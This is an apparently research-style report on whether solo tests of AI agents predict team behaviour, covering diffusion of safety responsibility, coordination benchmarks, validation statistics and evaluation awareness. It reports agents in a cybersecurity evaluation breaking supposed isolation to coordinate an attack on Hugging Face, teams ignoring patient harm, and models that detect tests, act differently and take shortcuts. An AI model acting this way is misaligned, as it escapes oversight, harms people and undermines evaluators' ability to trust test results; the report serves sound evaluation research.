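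| Task | Change for one agent | Change for the team | Team's shortfall with Opus 4.1 | Team's shortfall with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.07 | +0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.21 | +0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.02 | +0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Testing only single agents on the proposals would have shown almost no improvement and missed a very large one in the teams. This may be partly because the single agents already scored high. On the recommender, teams improved as much as single agents, so they stayed as far behind as before. The two GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

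*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), tested five Claude models on the two software tasks, using teams of one project manager and eight programmers. On the sepsis task, software built by Mythos Preview teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So even testing the whole team on one task did not predict how it would compare with a single agent on the other.

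These gaps are differences in how agents compromise between targets that can't all be met. The sepsis task requires catching 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, which costs at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so no agent can meet both targets. The researchers use the single agent's compromise as the standard. This is the right comparison for finding out whether solo tests predict team behaviour, but it doesn't show that the compromise was the best one.

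Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had a language model read the logs and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents, although any of a team's nine members could have done it.

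Across the five models, a single agent's safety score on the sepsis task was 0.241 higher than a team's. Controlling for the three behaviours in the regression reduced the difference to 0.039, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This figure may be too high, because the model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome and could have been biased towards finding faults in the runs that ended badly, though it had to quote evidence for each judgement. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender.

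The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably do so, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The agents evidently had the ability that the solo test measured, but in a team they often treated safety problems as outside their job.

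General ability ratings don't seem to predict group behaviour much better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compared eight models' results in a cooperative task with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.08, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship. The ordinary correlation, 0.16, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The clearest evidence against a link is a single reversal, in which o3-mini completed 50% of the maximum possible number of tasks and the more capable o3 completed 17%.

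### From one game to another

Before asking whether a game forecasts real work, one can ask whether it forecasts play with new partners in the same game. Researchers at DeepMind built Melting Pot for this purpose. The first version, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios, and the second, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), *Melting Pot 2.0*, has more than 250. Its agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. The method has three steps:

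1. Developers train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like.
2. The researchers put some of these agents into the same game with partners they have never met.
3. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, leaving out the partners.

In a resident scenario, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of working still succeeds when a few unfamiliar agents join. In a visitor scenario, they are the minority and may have to adopt other agents' conventions. In one such scenario, 16 players grow berries that ripen faster when most of the field is one colour. The four visitors get twice the reward from red berries, but the other twelve players plant green, so the visitors do best if they plant green too.

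The trained agents scored close to random on several groups of games, including the cooking game. In one cooking scenario, an agent that pressed buttons at random beat all the trained ones, because they got in the way of their competent partners and it did not. As with the Hanabi agents, success with familiar partners was a poor predictor of success with strangers. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune their agents carefully, so better ones may be possible.

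Melting Pot changes an agent's partners but keeps the game the same. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that varied both. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so only the surrounding code differed. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played games such as the stag hunt on a reality show. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with different times, places, numbers of players and partners.

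The average score was 0.426 out of a possible 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Several contestants said that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents were fitted too closely to the public scenarios. The final round also included some uncooperative partners, so harder conditions may explain part of the drop.

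The contest also gives some support to testing component skills. Before it began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need, such as persuasion or negotiation. Several of these labels were each associated with an average score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. Equations that used the labels, the type of scenario and the agents' roles predicted scores better than a single average did. That is an easy standard to beat, because some scenarios are harder than others, but the result suggests that knowing which skills a scenario demands helps to predict how well an agent will do in it.

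### From games to long work

The strongest positive evidence comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, usually with ten copies of a model in two groups of five. The same models then worked on scientific reports in four teams of two or three agents. The teams worked in turn, passed on their analyses and shared one computing budget. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the correct findings. Language models scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

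The table shows how much each score changed when a model's behaviour in a game rose by one standard deviation, with the other games, the model's size and its results on general benchmarks held constant:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts in more effort when the lowest effort limits everyone | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributes more towards a shared target | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
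| Gives more to its own group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Takes more from a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
| Takes more when its group can punish it | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Withdraws more from a pool to raise its own quality | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile robustly predicts how well its teams work, but only the last behaviour has a clear association in the same direction with all three outcomes. Models that gave more to their group, the cooperative choice, wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The profile may contain useful information, but the results don't support the general claim that more cooperative models do better work.

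Even the last row is hard to interpret. In that game, a player who withdraws w tokens has a quality of w/10. A group's output is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its members' qualities),

and both groups must reach 50 for anyone to earn the reward of 20 tokens, less what they withdrew. The pool holds 200 tokens. If all ten players withdraw 5, output is 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23, and everyone fails. If they withdraw 6, it is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54, and each player gains 14. If they withdraw 10, they succeed easily but gain only 10. Withdrawing more is therefore helpful up to 6 and wasteful after that, so an average withdrawal can't be read simply as greed.

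There are also statistical reasons for caution. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but a model's game scores are the same in all of them, so there are only 41 profiles from which to estimate the effects of 11 predictors that vary only between models. The equation also treats repeated results from one model as independent after accounting for those predictors, which probably makes the margins of error too small. The two behaviours that involve taking from a common resource seem too similar to separate. Their coefficients, +0.651 and −0.520, nearly cancel out, so a model that is one standard deviation greedier in both games has a predicted quality score only 0.13 higher. Fitting the equation to some families of models and predicting the others would be a better test.

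In the games, prompting the same models to think about the other players moved them closer to the best joint outcome, a result that avoids the problem of comparing different models. In the scientific work, a similar prompt slightly raised completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A fix that works in a game may therefore do little in a longer task, where agents have many other things to attend to.

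A model's score in a game may also depend on the story used to present the game. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the story changed a model's strategy even though the payoffs stayed the same. An office job would present the model with a different story, so evaluators would need to show that a test's result holds across several stories before using it to predict behaviour there.

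The best argument for games is that they take less time. One round of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 minutes for one run of the scientific work. But a reliable profile needs about 20 rounds, which take as long as three scientific runs. To predict performance on a single job, it would be simpler to run that job three times. A profile saves time only if it predicts performance on many different jobs, and the four scientific tasks are too similar to show whether it does.

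### From the laboratory to deployment

None of the studies above compares a team's laboratory score with the same team's performance in deployment. The clearest link between the two is that Anthropic designed its experiment with conflicting instructions after seeing similar behaviour in deployment. A real case shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and researchers can then use experiments to find which models and conditions make it more likely. Neither shows how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

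The assumptions behind a test can be wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent alone would have missed the contact between them.

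The incident shows that researchers need to check that agents are isolated before they interpret a result as the behaviour of isolated agents. The 58% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents join attacks. The agents were in contact, so their decisions were not independent, and the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. It also happened during an evaluation, not while the agents were serving customers.

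Isolated tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a team does something seriously harmful once in 1,000 jobs. A laboratory test of 400 runs, as many as Anthropic ran per model in the hidden-profile experiment, would miss it 67% of the time, since 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67. Even if 400 runs contain no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 75 failures a day at 10,000 jobs a day. These estimates assume that the laboratory runs resemble real jobs, which they may not, especially if the model identifies them as tests.

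### What a validation study needs

Isolated tests can still help diagnose a failure, as their defenders argue. The solo scores in the hidden-profile experiment, for example, rule out poor judgement of the full evidence as the main reason groups chose badly. Low scores can also be informative, because an agent that can't spot a liar among four scouts when their reports contradict one another will probably do no better in a long project with many more messages. But anyone who wants to choose between models, or estimate how often they will fail, needs evidence that the test scores predict results in real work.

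The obvious study would rank several models on the isolated test, rank them again on real jobs, and compare the two orders. Suppose that it includes five models and the orders agree except that the last two models change places. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9,

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. This looks like excellent agreement. But five models can come in 120 orders, and five of those give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the perfect match and the four that swap two neighbours. Another five give −0.9 or less. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation at least this strong in 10 of 120 cases, so p is about 0.08, which misses the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal passes.

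With ten models, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough for statistical significance at the 5% level, and with 20 models, about 0.45 is enough. These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods. All five models in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, are Claude models.

Noisy scores make the relationship between test results and real work look weaker than it is. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ is the reliability of the test, meaning the correlation between two repetitions of it, and R₂ is the reliability of the measure of real work. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a study would find about 0.6. Running each model more times reduces the noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few models.

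The scores also have to be correct. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) checked the first release of a game benchmark against its raw records. The software had sometimes recorded a default value as a model's choice, one game had the wrong equilibrium as its target, and a striking result about the wording of the games came from an unnoticed zero in the analysis. Any of these errors could create or hide a correlation between test scores and performance in real work. Researchers should publish the raw moves along with the scores.

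A good study would also compare the isolated test with a predictor that takes less effort, such as a general benchmark or a few trial runs of the job. If the test doesn't improve predictions beyond what those provide, it isn't worth running for this purpose. The researchers should write down their forecasts before they see the results, and make them for jobs and models that weren't used to design the test.

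Because there are few models to compare, researchers could also study changes to a single team. They could take 30 changes, such as a new prompt, an extra round of messages or a named safety lead, and measure the effect of each in both an isolated test and the full job. If the changes that help most in the test also help most in the job, developers could use the test to choose improvements, even if it could not predict failure rates.

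## How to test situational awareness and strategic planning together

Real work often needs situational awareness and strategic planning at the same time, which is one reason a test of either alone may not predict how well a model does real work. In the Jinja2 job, each agent had to know what its partner was writing and plan its own code around it. Researchers disagree about whether to test the two abilities separately or together, and the disagreement is hard to follow because "situational awareness" has two meanings.

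### Two meanings of situational awareness

The older meaning, awareness of the task, comes from the study of pilots, air traffic controllers and other people who make decisions in fast-changing conditions. In 1995, Mica Endsley defined situational awareness as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen to them next. An agent in the mine might see a teammate beside a block of ore, understand that the block needs two miners, and expect the teammate to strike on the next turn.

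The newer meaning of situational awareness is a language model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as which company trained it, whether it wrote a given text, and whether it is talking to a real user or being tested. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues built in 2024, measures this with more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a web page that tracks such scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85% on a shortened version. A model with that score could still fail to notice that a teammate has run out of wood.

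Some facts count as both kinds. In the single-round games described earlier, each copy knew that the other player ran the same model. This is a fact about the copy's own circumstances, and it also helps the copy predict its partner.

System cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, focus more on the newer meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful requests and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The alignment tests for the next version, Mythos 5.2, include a measure of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each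 test log, and a judge scores the log from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of logs, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Other cards show the same trend. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of a test significantly more often than earlier models. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on that model shows much higher evaluation awareness, with mixed evidence on how much it matters. None of these figures measures how well a model keeps track of its partners.

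### The case for separate tests and for joint tests

The best argument for separate tests is that a missing skill can rule out a behaviour. If a joint task requires an agent to know where its partner is, and the agent knows this in only 5% of runs, it can't succeed in more than 5% of them, however well it plans. Safety evaluators can use the same reasoning to argue that a model without situational awareness or without strategic planning could not evade human oversight in ways that require both.

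A low score on a separate test rules out a behaviour only if the agent lacks the skill and the real job doesn't make up for it. An agent may fail a test of awareness because the prompt was unhelpful. The harness on the real job may also supply what the agent lacks, as the dashboard of jobs did in the computing-budget experiment.

High separate scores settle much less. Suppose an agent understands the situation in 90% of runs and can't succeed without understanding it. Then

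P(success) = P(aware) × P(success | aware),

where the last term is the probability of success in the runs where the agent is aware. If its planning succeeds in 90% of those runs, it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all runs. If its planning succeeds in only half of them, it succeeds in 45%. A test of awareness would give 90% in both cases.

A separate planning test doesn't show which case applies, because its designers usually write the relevant facts into the prompt. On a real job, the agent has to find the facts itself, perhaps late and among many irrelevant ones, and then realise that they require a new plan. Many of the clinic agents described earlier had every fact they needed and still did not act. The three kinds of question in LLM-Coordination have a similar limit, because a model can answer each one correctly without having to connect them.

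To estimate P(success | aware) directly, researchers need to know whether the agent was aware in each run. People who study pilots sometimes pause a simulator, blank the displays and question the pilot about what was on them. Asking an AI agent "Where is Agent 2?" may prompt it to think about Agent 2 for the first time, but researchers can copy the agent mid-run, question the copy and let the original continue undisturbed. This would show how often an agent knew the relevant fact, and how often it failed despite knowing it.

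Even then, the runs where an agent was aware may make its planning look better than it is, because agents are more likely both to be aware and to plan well in easy runs. An experiment that controls what the agent knows avoids this problem.

### A two-by-two experiment

The simplest such experiment varies two things. Researchers either supply the facts about the situation or leave the agent to find them, and they either supply a planning aid or leave it out. The facts might be each partner's position, supplies and current job. The aid might be an instruction to write out the next five steps for every member of the team. With invented success rates:

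| | No planning aid | Planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent must find the facts** | 10% | 20% |
| **Researchers supply the facts** | 20% | 60% |

Each kind of help adds 10 points by itself. If the effects simply added up, both together would give 30%, but the rate is 60%. The interaction is the difference between what the facts add with the aid and what they add without it:

(60 − 20) − (20 − 10) = 30 percentage points.

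In this example, researchers who tested each kind of help alone would conclude that neither matters much, because an agent that knows the facts often can't turn them into a plan, and an agent with a good planning method often applies it to the wrong facts.

If instead the facts alone raised success to 55% and the aid added little more, the agents mainly lacked awareness. If success stayed low even with both, the agents probably had a different problem, such as failing to carry out a good plan.

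The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the bottom-right cell were 40% instead of 60%, the interaction would be 10 percentage points, even though each kind of help would double the success rate whether or not the other was present. The 60% in the table is higher than both the 40% predicted by doubling the success rate twice and the 36% predicted by multiplying the odds of success by the same factor twice.

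Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the errors in all four cells add up. With 100 runs per cell, the 30-point interaction in the example has a margin of error of about 16 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 250 runs per cell, or 1,000 in all.

The test also has to give facts, such as "this block needs three miners," separately from plans, such as "go to the north side and wait for the other two," because a prompt that includes both changes two things at once. Extra text can help or distract an agent whatever it contains, so the prompts without this help should include irrelevant text of about the same length.

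### ALEM

ALEM, the survival world described earlier, requires both situational awareness and strategic planning in the same episode. Each team has three agents: a forager, a miner and a warrior. They can descend through nine levels and earn 93 achievements, from collecting wood to crafting diamond armour. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if all three die. A program generates a new map for each episode and sets which trees, ores, monsters and building sites need several agents.

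On each turn, an agent reads a description of what is nearby and its last eight turns. It chooses one action and can also send a message of up to 400 characters and write up to 1,000 characters in a private scratchpad.

One message from a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent shows what the joint tasks involve. All three agents had to strike a tree on the same turn. The agent wrote that it would take the west side, sent teammates to the north and south sides, and told everyone to wait until all were ready. The plan was good, but the agent lost track of who was who. According to the log, the sender was Agent 0, but its message sent "Agent 0" to the north side and left Agent 1 without instructions.

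A single number, α, sets how hard the joint tasks are. It is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. A higher α shortens handovers and makes solo attempts riskier. It also makes roles matter more, because an agent that attempts another role's work succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on Easy and 10% on Hard. The number of joint tasks and the information agents can see about them stay the same, so α mostly changes how carefully a team must plan and act rather than how much its members must notice.

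Tessera and colleagues tested teams of 13 language models without any training on the game. They score base tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, separately from tasks that involve coordination. Each achievement counts once per episode, whichever agent earns it. These are some of the results on Hard, as percentages of the maximum reward:

| Team | Base tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
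| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Gemini on base tasks, and the difference is within the margin of error. But on coordination tasks it earned less than a quarter as much as Gemini, and less than half as much as either Gemma model in the table. Tessera and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at individual tasks without being good at coordination.

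This is good evidence, but priorities may explain part of the result. Joint tasks leave agents less time for base tasks, so a low coordination score could come from agents that could coordinate but preferred to gather their own materials. Three agents also share the world while they earn the base score, so it is not a solo baseline. In a separate check, a single Gemma 4 31B agent earned 12.8% of the base reward in a world without joint tasks, compared with 7.3% for a full team on Hard.

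The average total score was almost the same on all three difficulty settings (6.1%, 6.1% and 6.2%). Difficulty may still matter, because most models rarely got past the basic achievements and so had few points to lose on a harder setting. The three human players were the benchmark's own developers and played one world once, so their scores give only a rough idea of what people can do.

### What the ALEM experiments changed

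Tessera and colleagues then removed or reduced parts of the harness, one at a time, on Hard:

| Condition | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma 31B: coordination | Gemma 31B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No scratchpad | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Less reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

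For Gemini, "less reasoning" means the lowest level the developer allows, because users can't switch it off. For Gemma, it means none.

Messages, scratchpad entries and reasoning traces each contain a mixture of situational awareness and planning. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label 7,167 of them by what they did. About 28% of Gemini's messages described a teammate's condition or needs, which helps awareness, but 41% assigned an action to a teammate and 51% laid out a sequence of future steps. Removing messages therefore takes away both knowledge about partners and a way to agree on plans.

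Gemini and Gemma use the scratchpad differently. Gemini wrote an ordered plan in 69% of its entries, compared with 33% for Gemma, which more often recorded positions and health that the next observation would show anyway. Removing the scratchpad mainly reduces Gemini's planning and takes away little that is useful to Gemma, which fits the scores. But Gemini played only ten episodes per condition, so chance may account for some of its 4.4-point drop. A model from Gemini's own family labelled the entries, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgement.

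Reducing reasoning mainly affects planning, although both models also used their reasoning to work out what teammates were doing. With less reasoning, Gemini's average scratchpad entry shrank from 207 characters to 69, and its turn-by-turn plans almost disappeared. Gemma's average entry grew from 153 characters to 228, apparently because it reasoned there instead.

Gemini's score of 17.5% fell by 7.8 points with less reasoning and by 4.4 points without a scratchpad. These losses can't be added together because they may overlap. If they are separate, a team with both changes would score 5.3%. If the scratchpad helps only by storing the results of reasoning, the team might score close to 9.7%. The researchers did not test both changes together, so we can't tell which estimate is right.

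Another experiment varied how much information Gemma 31B had about joint actions. In one version, the prompt contained a full guide to survival, roles and crafting, but did not explain how joint actions work. The other version added the rules for joint actions and cues during play, such as how many agents a nearby tree needs or how many steps remain to finish a handover. With these additions, the coordination score rose from 0.7% to 8.8%, while the base score fell from 10.1% to 7.3%.

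This is the clearest change to awareness in the study, though the rules also include some advice on how to act, such as approaching a target from different sides. The researchers added the rules and the cues together, so the result doesn't show which helped. If most of the improvement came from the cues, Gemma has trouble noticing opportunities, but if it came from the rules, Gemma didn't know how the game worked.

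Together with the reasoning experiment, these results fill three of the four cells in a two-by-two design. The table gives Gemma's coordination scores:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules or cues for joint actions** | Not tested | 0.7% |
| **Rules and cues** | 5.5% | 8.8% |

With the rules and cues, reasoning added 3.3 points. Without them, it can have added at most 0.7, because the missing score can't be below zero. If the published averages were exact, the interaction would be at least 2.6 points, but the larger scores have errors of around two points, so even its direction is uncertain. The estimate still suggests that reasoning helps Gemma coordinate mainly when it is given the rules and cues. Testing the missing condition, with no reasoning, rules or cues, would take little extra work, and a stronger model would be preferable.

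### Teams of different models

Copies of one model can often predict each other easily. Agents in a team of different models have less familiar partners, so they need more situational awareness. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on Hard and compared each with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 points, and five of the six scored higher on base tasks.

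Role assignment also affected scores. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner. The same three models averaged 11.9% in their own teams.

The researchers suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan. This is plausible, but mixed teams would probably score below the average of same-model teams even without that trouble. Suppose a task needs all three agents, and three models are independently ready in time with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Teams made of three copies of one model succeed 73%, 22% and 22% of the time, an average of 39%. A mixed team succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32% of the time, even with no misunderstanding between agents. The mixed team does worse than the average because, when a task needs every agent, a strong agent adds more to a strong team than to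 a weak one.

A better baseline would be to estimate each model's reliability from its own team, then use those estimates to predict the mixed team's score. If the mixed team scored below that prediction, that would be evidence that unfamiliar partners are harder to understand. Each of these teams also played only 10 or 20 episodes, so the differences between teams are uncertain.

### When agents recognise the test

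A joint test is supposed to measure an agent's awareness of its task, but awareness of being tested can distort the result. An agent may behave differently if it recognises the test than if it believes its partners and users are real. If it recognises the test, it might be unusually considerate, or it might let a simulated patient wait because nobody will be harmed.

When asked, recent models can often distinguish logs of tests from logs of real use. Needham and colleagues showed this in 2025 with 1,000 logs. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models newer logs, including coding sessions, and asked questions such as whether an interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test log as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The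 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what a model can detect when asked, which may differ from what it thinks about during a job. They also depend on which model wrote the real-use logs, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. All six judges in that comparison rated logs written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural. A test of mixed teams could have the same problem, since changing a teammate may also change how artificial the situation looks.

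Models that appear to detect tests are sometimes only responding to the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models did better than chance at telling tests from real use. The researchers then varied format separately from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked casual. The best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at detection fell to chance.

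Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision is reasonable despite the finding, since awareness may have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on a particular model or test.

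What an agent thinks the test is for may matter more. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). When the models' reasoning showed that they had guessed what the test measured, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

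Those two rates are only correlated, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised its performance, while telling it the wrong purpose lowered its performance.

The same misunderstanding could affect tests of coordination. If an unknown agent writes "please stop your job, mine is more urgent," the message looks a lot like a planted instruction. An agent that believes the test is about security might ignore it and appear bad at coordinating. No experiment described here has measured this, but evaluators could easily look for it in the agents' reasoning.

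Newer models may respond differently from older ones to being told they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts agents to take a shortcut. Adding one line that told the agents the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, chosen because the line seemed likely to matter there, but it suggests that a check on an older model may not hold for its successor.

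Evaluation awareness can also create a false effect in a two-by-two experiment, because a neat list of every partner's position and needs may look artificial. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 30% of runs without the list and 70% of runs with it, and succeeds in 70% of the runs where it suspects a test and 50% of the runs where it doesn't. Adding the list then raises its success rate from 56% to 64% even if the agent never uses the facts in it, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the extra 8 points to awareness of the task.

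### Checks for a joint test

The most obvious check is to make the test more realistic. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models detect synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Such obstacles are hard to avoid in a coordination test, which usually needs a shortage or a conflict. Models can identify even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools are inconsistent. Tests that use real code and tools, as the merge queue does, should have fewer such clues.

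Researchers can also measure how recognisable a test is by mixing its logs with logs of real work and asking a judge model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues recommend taking the real logs from the same model family as the judge. For coordination tests, the real logs should also come from teams of agents, because otherwise the judge might separate them just by noticing whether there are several agents.

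Reading the agents' reasoning helps to show what they thought the test was for. But an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of runs in which agents voice suspicion is best treated as a minimum. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. This method requires access to a model's internals, which most outside researchers don't have for commercial models.

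Neither kind of measurement shows how much awareness changed the score. This is cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports how often evaluation awareness shaped a choice but gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect. Suppose a team succeeds in 80% of runs and awareness affects 43% of all runs. The success rate without awareness could then be as low as 37%, if every affected run succeeded only because of it, or as high as 100%, if awareness caused all the failures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

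A better check is to vary what the agents believe about the test's purpose and see whether the score changes. In the two-by-two experiment, researchers could run every cell twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added sentence explaining what the test measures. This gives eight cells, or 800 runs at 100 per cell. If the interaction between facts and planning aid is about the same with and without the explanation, the agents' guesses about the purpose probably don't explain it. The added sentence has to be neutral, because "this test measures whether you consult your partners" would also tell the agents what to do.

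The last check is to compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which investigators search for failures. For a team of agents, researchers would need to find real cases in which one agent had information that should have changed another's plan, then check whether the plan changed. Matching such cases to a test is difficult, and Hsu and Arnesen call their own matches approximate even though each involved only one agent.
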